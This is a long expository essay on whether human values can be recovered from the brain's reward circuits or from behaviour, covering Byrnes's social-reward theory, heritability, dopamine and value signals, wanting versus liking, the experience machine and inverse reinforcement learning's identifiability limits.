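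Byrnes's circuit suggests how the feeling could arise. Suppose a young biologist misstates a result in a meeting, and a senior colleague turns to look at her and frowns. Detectors in her brainstem respond to the face and the eye contact, and switch on a signal that marks her as thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, her attention jumps to her colleague and away from her own bodily sensations.

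Her cortex has learned what displeasure feels like and what it looks like in other people, and the two concepts overlap. One of her predictors learned to recognise displeasure from her own experience, and it now responds to her impression of her colleague's displeasure, which Byrnes calls a transient empathetic simulation. The steering subsystem therefore receives two signals together, one indicating that she is thinking about a person and the other indicating displeasure, and it treats the combination as another person's displeasure.

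The reward she gets depends on two further settings. The first is whether she regards the other person as a friend or an enemy. Her colleague has been kind to her, so she regards him as friendly, and his displeasure produces a negative reward. The second is her level of physiological arousal, which rises because his opinion matters to her career. This makes the negative reward stronger, so his frown hurts more than the same frown from a friendly neighbour would.

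Since her colleague is looking at her, his displeasure is about her. After enough moments like this, her brain learns to treat disapproval as unpleasant in itself. Other predictors extend the reaction to times when she is alone. She may cringe when she remembers the meeting, and check her slides twice before the next one because she imagines the frown. She now wants to be accurate in front of this colleague, although her genes contain nothing about slides or biology.

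In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives names to the four rewards that this circuit would produce:

| | The other person has a feeling in general | The other person has a feeling about me |
|---|---|---|
| I see them as a friend | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good to me and their displeasure feels bad | Approval reward: their pleasure with me feels good and their displeasure feels bad |
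| I see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their displeasure feels good to me and their pleasure feels bad | Provocation reward: annoying them feels good |

Byrnes thinks sympathy reward leads people to want their friends to be happy, while approval reward leads them to want their friends and idols to like them, credit them for helping and not blame them for harm. He also thinks approval reward leads to pride and much of people's willingness to follow social norms.

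In Byrnes's experience, compassionate people aren't necessarily the ones who most want admiration, even though the same circuit produces both traits. He suggests that the balance depends on what triggers the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a person in the corner of her eye but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly learn from moments when others are thinking about her, so she will end up wanting admiration more than she wants other people to be happy. If this is right, a small inherited difference in what catches a person's attention can lead to a large difference in values.

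Byrnes gives several reasons for thinking that the wish to be liked or admired is innate. Children want respect from a very early age, even when it brings them nothing else. He would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him. He also believes that the wish exists in every culture but varies a lot between people, as sensitivity to pain does, and is almost absent in some psychopaths. These are mostly everyday observations, and learning could explain some of them. If admiration from important people has usually brought benefits, it could have become rewarding in itself, like the sound before the dog's treat.

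Researchers who study norms disagree about how much of this genes specify. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes rejects the prevailing view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes an account based on cultural evolution instead. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed norms on by acting as reward and punishment. Byrnes's circuit fits between these positions, because it is innate but responds to other people's feelings and contains no rules, so the norms themselves would have to come from culture.

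### How well the biology supports the theory

Marblestone's essay cites several findings in support of the division. In the first, a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the cell types in the mouse brain and found a disproportionate number in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The theory predicts this, because a subsystem full of specific innate circuits should need many kinds of cells, while one that learns can repeat a general design. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types even if the cortex contained innate concepts. The number of cell types also does not show what the cells do.

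Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard studied how isolation affects mice. Being alone puts a mouse into an aversive state, comparable to loneliness, that makes it seek company and interact more when it is reunited with others. The researchers identified circuits in the hypothalamus involved in this response. This result is more relevant to values because it links a social want to the region where Byrnes expects innate drives to be. However, a circuit that responds to the absence of other mice doesn't have to recognise anything as abstract as a colleague's opinion.

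The songbird research shows how an animal can be rewarded for matching something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song and then practises thousands of times. Dopamine neurons, which carry signals involved in reward, respond according to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires. Human social rewards may not work the same way, and Marblestone's suggestion that the bird relies on something like one of Byrnes's predictors is an interpretation.

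Studies of rats come closer to sympathy. Byrnes cites one in which rats released other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. He acknowledges that this behavior does not require his circuit, because rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, and hearing that squeak might be innately rewarding.

The part of the theory that would explain shame is the least tested. Byrnes published a revised account as a preprint in May 2026 and still describes it as a sketch. He is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, less so about the empathetic simulations, and regards the particular social circuits as speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has identified the neurons that would signal that one is thinking about another person, or those that would record whether that person is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes guesses that both are in the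 hypothalamus. He suggests that researchers find a brainstem circuit that detects faces, trace where its signals go, and study those places one at a time. Marblestone thinks that testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Some researchers also dispute the division itself. Byrnes says the neuroscientist Tony Zador's work implicitly rejects it. Zador's 2019 critique of pure learning discusses innateness and learning in the brain as a whole, without separating the cortex from the brainstem. Byrnes suspects that Zador had not considered the division, which would make the disagreement weaker. He expects clearer opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that the mind contains many innate specialised modules. Other researchers compare the cortex to an AI system that evolution has already trained,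 so it starts life with useful abilities. If they are right, Turner's argument is weaker too, because some concepts might develop in predictable places.

Byrnes has some support among neuroscientists. He cites Randall O'Reilly as endorsing a cortex that learns from scratch, and a 2023 paper in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph claim that the cortex does not control newborns' movements. But he says his confidence comes mostly from how many facts about the brain and behaviour he can explain by assuming the theory is true. That is a reason to take it seriously, but he is judging his own explanations, and someone who began with innate modules might find theirs equally satisfying.

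### The objection from twin studies

In 2022, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory gives genes too small a role. His main evidence is that values are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the variation in values between people. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest method doubles the difference between the correlations for the two kinds of twins. If a political attitude correlates at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, its heritability is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 40%.

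Pope accepts that genes matter. On AXRP, he said his first guess for any behavioural trait, including values, would be half genetic and half environmental. This rule of thumb is not far from what Armitage and colleagues found for the liking of sweetness. Pope expects the choice of a particular religion to be among the least genetic traits.

Miller also argued that shard theory seems to imply that genes have most of their effect before birth and that experience then takes over. Heritability should therefore fall as people grow up, but for behavioural traits it tends to rise. He added that genetic differences affect the structure of the whole brain, including the cortex. Finally, he thought that Turner's argument proved too much, because if genes could not specify a value without locating it in the adult brain, they could not specify a heart either. Genes build hearts and retinas without any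 access to the finished organ. They produce slightly different versions, and selection keeps those that work.

Byrnes's replies to the first two points are strong. He argues that heritability should rise with age if his theory is right. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing may never have heard an authoritarian argument. By adulthood, she will have met more people and ideas and had time to find the ones that suit her. Some rewards also change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty. As for the cortex, Byrnes already assumes that genes set its large-scale structure, and inherited differences in that structure could make people learn different things.

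The third point misses part of Turner's argument. A heart grows according to much the same plan in everyone, so genes can specify the nerves that connect to it. But a concept of death forms in different neurons in different people, and a child may not have one. Turner and Pope replied that they were describing a constraint on how genes can influence values, much as chemistry constrains what can happen inside a cell. Miller is right, however, that such a constraint doesn't rule out an evolved function. Selection could have favoured people who avoided death or cared for their relatives through any available indirect route, including the predictors Byrnes describes.

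Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked how simple reward circuits could make separated twins similar in how often they pray or go to church, assuming that they are. Pope called this one of the more difficult cases. He suggested that genes might affect how rewarding a person finds awe, and that someone who enjoys awe more may be drawn to religious services. Genes could influence religiosity indirectly in this way, but Pope offered no evidence that they do. He also says that shard theory does not predict any particular level of heritability, although it probably rules out extreme ones. Twin studies refute the idea that people are born as blank slates, but can do little to decide between shard theory and Miller's view.

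### What heritability can show about shared values

Most of the things people would call human values, such as caring about one's children, are shared by nearly everyone. Heritability is a poor guide to these values, as it is to the liking for sweetness, because it measures only differences between people.

Suppose that researchers score how much parents care about their children on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone starts from 90. Genetic differences then raise or lower a person's score by 1, with equal probability, and so do differences in experience, independently of the genetic ones. A quarter of parents score 88, half score 90 and a quarter score 92. The variance due to genes is 1² = 1, and the variance due to experience is also 1. Heritability is the genetic share of the total, which is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Here is how it changes when the differences between people change:

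| Effect of genetic differences | Effect of differences in experience | Heritability |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | ±1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 50% |
| ±1 | ±3 | 1/(1 + 9) = 10% |
| None | ±1 | 0/(0 + 1) = 0% |

The calculation leaves out the 90 points that all parents have in common. Those points could come from genes that everyone carries or from an upbringing that everyone received, and the percentages would be the same. In the second row, heritability falls to 10% because people's experiences differ more, although nobody's genes have changed. In the third row, heritability is zero, but love of one's children could still be entirely innate.

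High heritability for religiosity or political attitudes would show that, in the population studied, people with different genes tended to end up with different attitudes, perhaps because they differed in awe, fear or the wish for approval. It wouldn't show that genes contain anything about gods or governments. To find out whether a shared value is innate, researchers need other evidence, such as how infants behave before they have had much chance to learn and whether the value appears in societies that have little else in common.

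## Can an objective function be read from the brain?

Neuroscientists can record some of the activity in the reward circuits that genes build, so a researcher might measure these circuits directly and set aside how they evolved. If some signal in the brain rose and fell with how good each option was for the person choosing, a complete record of it would come close to an objective function. The two main candidates neuroscientists have studied are a signal that animals use to learn what to expect and a signal that tracks how much people will give up for what they are offered.

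### What dopamine neurons signal

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys receiving drops of juice. At first, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, the neurons fired less than usual when it was due. The explanation is that the neurons signal the difference between the outcome an animal expected and the one it got. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) count this explanation among the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience.

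Reinforcement learning has a formula for this difference, the reward-prediction error:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward the animal has just received, *V*(now) is the future reward it expected from its previous situation, and *V*(next) is the future reward it expects from the situation it has just entered. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal corrects its old prediction by adding *α* × *δ*, where *α* is its learning rate.

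Suppose a drop of juice is worth 10 units, nothing follows it, and *α* is 0.5. A monkey sees the light three times, but the experimenter withholds the juice on the third trial.

| Trial | Prediction at the light | Reward | Prediction error | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

A researcher who recorded only the dopamine neurons would see the errors and not the rewards. An error of 5 could mean that the monkey got 10 units when it expected 5, or that it got 5 when it expected nothing. To work out the reward, the researcher would also need to know the monkey's predictions. Because a fully predicted reward produces no error, juice that always arrived on schedule would barely show up in the recording, however much the monkey cared about it.

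Brain imaging has found similar error signals in people, in the ventral striatum and other areas that process reward. But Mineault and colleagues cite later evidence that dopamine signals can represent a whole distribution of possible rewards, or several kinds of reward at once, so there may be no single *r* to recover.

### A common currency for comparing goods

A person choosing between a meal and a concert ticket is comparing things that have little in common. Economists say only that people choose as if they had placed both on one scale. Many neuroeconomists, who study the brain processes behind such choices, think the brain really has such a scale, which they call a common currency. Levy and Glimcher (2012) combined earlier brain-imaging results in *The root of all value* and concluded that the main area representing value on this scale is in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal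 cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes. They suggested that this finding could give researchers a tool for measuring preferences.

Bownds (2009), in *where our brain computes value*, quotes the summary of one such experiment, in which researchers scanned people making real purchases of food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in a single area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with how much the buyers valued goods of all three kinds. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, which criticises the common-currency view, describes a finding that part of this region tracks the rate at which people trade money for the chance to see attractive faces. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, offered people lotteries either on a screen or through headphones. A program trained to recognise the value of the lotteries people saw from brain activity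 alone could also recognise the value of those they heard.

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys give another reason to think that the signals concern value. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes neurons that respond to an odour associated with a particular juice, but respond less after the monkey has drunk its fill of that juice. The odour and the juice have not changed, so the neurons cannot simply be identifying them.

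### The case against a value signal

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not use a common currency of value for most choices. A value in this sense is a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and does not depend on what else is available. They accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it has to. But a person looking for a flat might compare the rents, take the cheaper flat if the difference is large, and otherwise compare the locations. Simple rules like this predict many of the choices that economists explain with utility functions, without giving any option an overall score.

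They also think researchers have misread the recordings. In a 1999 experiment on monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This response looks more like the result of a comparison than like the values being compared. Some neurons in the region fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Many experiments use only a few options, so neurons that only identified each option could appear to track its value by chance.

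Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value, two 0.05 ml offers of juice presented together should produce roughly the same activity as a single 0.10 ml offer, even if the animal has never seen that combination. To their knowledge, nobody had tried this.

Even perfect recordings would not show whether the supposed value areas of the brain represent value or just preference, because researchers have no way of measuring value that does not rely on preference. They infer an item's value from people's choices, so anything that affects choice, such as attention, will correlate with value. Experimenters can make people prefer an item by drawing attention to it, without changing the item, and activity in the supposed value areas changes too.

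Animals can also learn what to do without storing what each action is worth. Hayden and Niv describe a type of reinforcement learning in which one component estimates how well things are going overall and another adjusts the tendency to take each action. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the tendencies after enough training may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal behaves as well as it can, but we can't tell from these numbers that the second action was better than the first or that the fourth was as good as the third.

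Some experiments suggest that people learn like this. In a 2015 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the less rewarding option of the first pair and the less punishing option of the second. They tended to choose the one that sometimes punished them over the one that sometimes rewarded them. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one member of each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

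In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that this kind of learning still depends on a common currency. In the juice example, the animal's tendencies changed because some actions brought more reward than others, and the same process could compare food with safety. The currency operates while the animal learns, not when it chooses. Sripada makes a similar point about shortcuts, since people have to decide which one to use. Experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths suggest that people learn to choose by weighing accuracy against time and effort.

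Sripada also thinks a common currency can explain some apparently irrational choices. Suppose two job candidates are about equally popular, Ana for her personality and Ben for his work ethic. If Amy, who is much like Ana, also applies, Ana loses about half her support and Ben keeps nearly all of his. This would happen if employers shifted their attention between the two qualities as they added up each candidate's advantages. When they thought about work ethic, only Ben would gain, but when they thought about personality, Ana and Amy would share the gains.

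These replies are more useful for explaining choices than for reading an objective function from an adult's brain. The animal that learned from drops of juice no longer has a record of how many drops each action yielded, so a researcher who examined its tendencies after training could not recover those amounts. If Ana's score depends on whether Amy has applied, measuring it doesn't give Ana a fixed place in a ranking. Sripada concedes that people who use a shortcut are not choosing directly by value, and he calls the evidence overall contested. His article is a theoretical argument with no new experiment, and he cites no one who has run the test with combined offers.

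Researchers have also tried interfering with the supposed value areas, with mixed results. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex changed choices, as it should if neurons there represent the value of offers. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the inner part of this region in rats did not change their choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can make simple choices without the orbitofrontal cortex if they have experienced the outcomes before. They discuss the alternative that the region represents how a task is structured, which would help an animal predict many things, including value. According to *Orbitofrontal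 cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), value signals also appear in the striatum, the thalamus and other parts of the frontal cortex, and interfering with these areas changes decisions too, so there is no single obvious place to read off a person's values.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has shown that the processes that make an animal pursue a reward are partly separate from those that make the animal enjoy it. He calls them "wanting" and "liking". He measures liking by watching rats' faces. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

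In 1989, Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons in some rats' reward circuits. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the rats' faces showed as much liking as before. Later, the team studied mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels. These mice ran faster to a sweet reward than normal mice did, but showed no more liking when they tasted it. Liking depends less on dopamine than on small areas that respond to opioids, one of which occupies about a cubic millimetre of a rat's brain.

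An animal can even want something painful. In an experiment that Berridge's laboratory published in 2020, a metal rod gave rats an electric shock whenever they touched it. The researchers stimulated part of the amygdala while the rats were near the rod, and the rats kept going back to touch it, even though they had every opportunity to learn that it hurt.

A researcher who tried to read values from brain signals would probably find wanting rather than liking. Dopamine is more closely connected to wanting, and neuroeconomists identify value signals by matching brain activity to choices. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that this way of defining value leaves out liking. Economists draw a similar distinction between decision utility and experienced utility. In both cases, satisfying the first does not guarantee the second, so a machine that served the wanting signal would bring the rat its rod whether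 or not the rat liked it.

Past signals are not always a good guide even to wanting. A researcher with a complete record of the earlier prediction errors of Pope's salt-starved rats would have expected them to avoid the sprayer. Sotala takes such experiments as evidence that the brain can recalculate how attractive something is when the body's needs change.

### A programme to infer the brain's loss functions

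Engineers usually train an artificial neural network by adjusting it to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing. A loss function is an objective function with the sign reversed. Mineault and colleagues propose that neuroscientists work out the loss and reward functions of the human brain so that engineers can build some of them into AI systems. They would keep rewards that support cooperation and caution, and discard any that lead to aggression or the pursuit of power.

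The most developed of the proposed methods uses artificial neural networks. Researchers train networks with different loss functions on a task that the brain also performs, such as recognising objects, and then check which network's internal activity best predicts recordings from the brain. The loss function of the best network is a guess at what the brain learned to do. Researchers could also look for rewards directly in the brain's wiring, its prediction errors or behaviour, or compare the drives that humans share with other animals.

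| Method | Data it needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Compare trained networks with brains | Recordings made to tell rival models apart, across many kinds of behaviour | Different loss functions fit the brain about equally well |
| Trace the circuits that produce rewards | Wiring diagrams, recordings and large genetic studies, mainly of flies and mice | Few tools link a circuit's structure to what it does |
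| Work back from prediction errors | Recordings from reward circuits, plus the animal's predictions | The signals differ between neurons and change with the animal's state |
| Combine inverse reinforcement learning with brain data | Behaviour and brain activity during natural decisions | Current methods handle only small problems and make doubtful assumptions about rationality |
| Compare drives across species | Behaviour and brain anatomy from many mammals | Little is known about most innate rewards |

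The first obstacle has already slowed progress. A benchmark called Brain-Score ranks artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues found that its vision scores on nine datasets had barely improved in six years, although networks had become much better at most other things. In a study they cite, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted podcast listeners' brain activity equally well, so researchers could not tell from the match which task, if either, the brain was performing.

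Even an accurate reward function for a person would be complicated. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person until she has drunk enough, while food can remain tempting after a full meal. What people find rewarding also changes as they age. Mineault and colleagues say that nobody knows in detail how learned rewards such as money develop from innate ones, and that social rewards such as affection are less well understood than food. Byrnes's proposal to study the steering subsystem addresses the same gap, and Mineault and colleagues think it overlaps with their own.

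Asking people what they want is also much faster than scanning them. Mineault and colleagues estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, whereas the best method they list for decoding text from functional MRI recovers about 7. They conclude that brain data would be worth collecting only if it supplied something behaviour could not, or supplied it more cheaply. In one study they describe, training language models on scans of people making moral decisions brought no benefit, although the dataset may have been too small.

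### From reward to values

Even if neuroscientists overcame all these obstacles and could list everything that a person's brain treats as rewarding, they would only know what trains her. They would still need a theory of how values depend on rewards to work out what she values.

Sotala's theory builds on his definition of values as concepts that group rewarding situations together. In his theory, these concepts encode the brain's value function, its estimate of future reward, partly through the good or bad feelings attached to them. For instance, someone who has been assaulted on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there again. He calls concepts instrumental values if they lose their appeal when they stop leading to reward. Other concepts keep their appeal, and the person then values them for their own sake. He conjectures that values are tied more to liking than to wanting,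 because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion.

A machine built on this theory would find out what rewards a person and how she feels about different concepts. To judge an unfamiliar future, it would estimate how much reward she would get from living in it. But she might get the most reward if the machine rewrote her brain. Sotala would have the machine check whether she approves of the plan under her present values, and rule it out if she doesn't. This safeguard is sensible and fits his definition, since her horror at the idea is itself a feeling attached to a concept. However, it gives her present feelings priority over the reward she would receive. He also admits that his theory does not fully explain why people act against desires that they endorse, and that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

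Electrical stimulation of the brain shows how much reward can differ from values. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. In later experiments, some rats pressed it thousands of times an hour, and hungry rats chose the stimulation over food. In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, but she soon demanded it back. A map of her reward circuits would show the device as one of the most important things in her life, but not that she had asked her relatives to limit her access to it.

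One could object that such stimulation causes wanting without much liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulation that made rats eat more did not make them like sugar more. If so, the woman may have wanted to be rid of the device only because she disliked a compulsion, and people might still value whatever they enjoyed.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a case that avoids this objection. His hypothetical machine could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is not brave or kind. If he was right,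 people value some things apart from how their experiences feel. A record of reward signals could not capture these values, because the machine could produce the same signals as a real friendship.

Surveys support Nozick's prediction but make it less clear why people refuse the machine. When Dan Weijers (2014) put the scenario to students, 84% refused. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could return to their real lives. When he told them nothing about those lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were prisoners, 87% stayed, and when he told them they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did. If people refused Nozick's machine mainly because they valued reality, far more students should have chosen to leave De Brigard's. He suggests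 that many people prefer the life they are used to.

His samples were small, and those who stayed may have done so for the friends and plans they already had, even knowing these were simulated, rather than for pleasure. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that the method of delivery matters too. In their study, 29% of people would use the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences, perhaps because someone who takes a pill goes on living in the world. When the pill instead improved how well they functioned, 89% would take it.

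These results weaken the claim that contact with reality matters a great deal to nearly everyone, but they do not show that people value only reward. Most people turn down Nozick's machine, and someone who cared only about experiences would have no reason to do so, because the machine offers experiences as good as anyone could wish for.

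## Can values be worked out from behaviour plus knowledge of the mechanism?

Brain recordings are expensive and hard to interpret, whereas anyone can watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, means inferring the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Engineers can easily write down a reward for chess, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but it is unclear what the reward for scrambling an egg should be.

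Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

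Every method of this kind needs an assumption about how people get from wanting something to doing something. The simplest is that they always take the best option. A common alternative, called noisy or Boltzmann rationality, is that they usually do:

probability of choosing an option ∝ *e*^(value of the option)

If cake is worth 2 to someone and fruit is worth 1, she takes the cake *e*²/(*e*² + *e*¹) = 73% of the time. A learner works backwards from the 73% to infer that cake is worth 1 more to her than fruit. It cannot tell values of 2 and 1 from values of 12 and 11, but this doesn't matter, because she would make the same choices either way.

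Other ambiguities are less obvious. Suppose a woman values eating cake at a bakery at 10 and everything else at 0. She would behave identically if entering the bakery were worth 4, eating the cake were worth 6, and leaving without eating cost her 4, because in both cases she gets a total of 10 if she goes in and eats and 0 if she goes in and leaves without eating. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows more generally that even unlimited observations of a noisily rational person determine her reward only up to changes of this sort. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous ranges of situations and actions.

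A learner that gets these adjustments slightly wrong can do a lot of harm. If it kept the 4 points for entering the bakery but lost the penalty for leaving, a machine serving this woman would send her in and out all day. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even a slight confusion of this kind, between what people want for itself and what they want for its results, can make a machine serve them very badly.

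### Four explanations for a slice of cake

All of this assumes that people are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the procedure, rational or not, that turns the reward into actions. The result is a policy *π*, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

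*p*(*R*) = *π*

An observer sees the policy and has to work out the other two. Suppose that a woman can have cake or fruit every afternoon and always takes the cake. At least four planner-reward pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | Prediction | Help it would justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and loves cake | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward | Cake | Bring her cake |
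| She is perfectly anti-rational and hates cake | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward | Cake | Keep cake away from her |
| She is a bundle of reflexes with no goal | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake | None, since nothing makes her better or worse off |
| She wants to be healthy but has a bias towards sugar | Cake 0, fruit 1 | Adds 2 to the option with more sugar, then takes the higher total | Cake | Serve fruit and keep cake out of sight |

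Observing more of her behaviour may not reveal what she values. If she asks her husband to stop buying cake, she sounds like someone who wants to be healthy and doesn't trust herself. But a rational cake lover would make the same request if she also enjoyed making it, and an anti-rational woman would make it if she hated making it. If she is just a bundle of reflexes, the request is one more reflex.

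Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even for an observer who knows the whole policy and would learn nothing from watching further. It also cannot rule out any planner that produces the policy for at least one reward function. Computer scientists call results like this no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a method cannot succeed without assumptions about the problem.

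A machine might try to limit the damage by hedging. Define its regret as the reward it could have obtained for the woman minus the reward it did obtain. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that hedging can only do so much:

worst regret of any given policy ≥ ½ × worst regret of any policy at all

Suppose one food is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and the machine has no information about which is which. If it serves cake and she hates cake, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average and its regret is 1, the lowest any policy can guarantee. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where Armstrong and Mindermann presented their paper, thought that Everitt and colleagues had already established most of this part and that the next result was more important.

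Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. They call the missing ingredient a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning already makes one such assumption, that people do roughly what is best for them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes this as "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice".

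### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Explaining a woman's behaviour by a bias towards sugar may seem less contrived than saying she hates cake and always acts against her own interests, so preferring the simplest explanation might pick out the right pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner-reward pair that fits the woman also generates her policy, because a program can run the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding a line to that program that tells it to ignore all rewards produces the bundle of reflexes. Adding a line that assigns 1 point to whatever the policy does produces the rational cake lover, and reversing both the reward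 and the planner then produces the anti-rational explanation. If the policy takes a million bits to describe and each addition takes a hundred, all three explanations are within about a hundred bits of the minimum.

They also prove that every pair has an opposite of almost the same length. If the woman really wants to be healthy but has a bias towards sugar, we can reverse all her rewards and replace her planner with one that first reverses whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so she still takes the cake, but now she counts as someone who wants to be unhealthy. The two explanations differ in length by only a few instructions, and which of them is shorter can depend on the programming language.

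Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the three simple ones. A full account of someone's biases has to say how strong each one is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes but have not found one.

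This last claim is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. A very complex explanation can still be the shortest way to produce someone's behaviour if the behaviour is equally complex. The failure of past searches shows only that a simple rule would be hard to find. The NIPS reviewer asked for more support for an earlier, formal version of the claim, but found the authors' reply convincing enough to raise the paper's score. The result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity cannot safely distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

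Physicists also have theories that no observation could tell apart. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer launching a satellite would get the same answer from either theory. But a machine choosing between the explanations in the table would act differently depending on its choice, because it would bring cake if it chose one and hide the cake if it chose another.

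### Looking inside

The theorems treat the planner as a function from rewards to actions and ignore how it works, so knowing the mechanism might help. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She can fold, or she can call, which ends the hand and pays whoever has the better cards. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will.

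If Alice were a computer program, a researcher could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it was below one half. The researcher could tell from the code what Alice wants only by trusting that the programmer had correctly labelled one quantity as the chance of winning.

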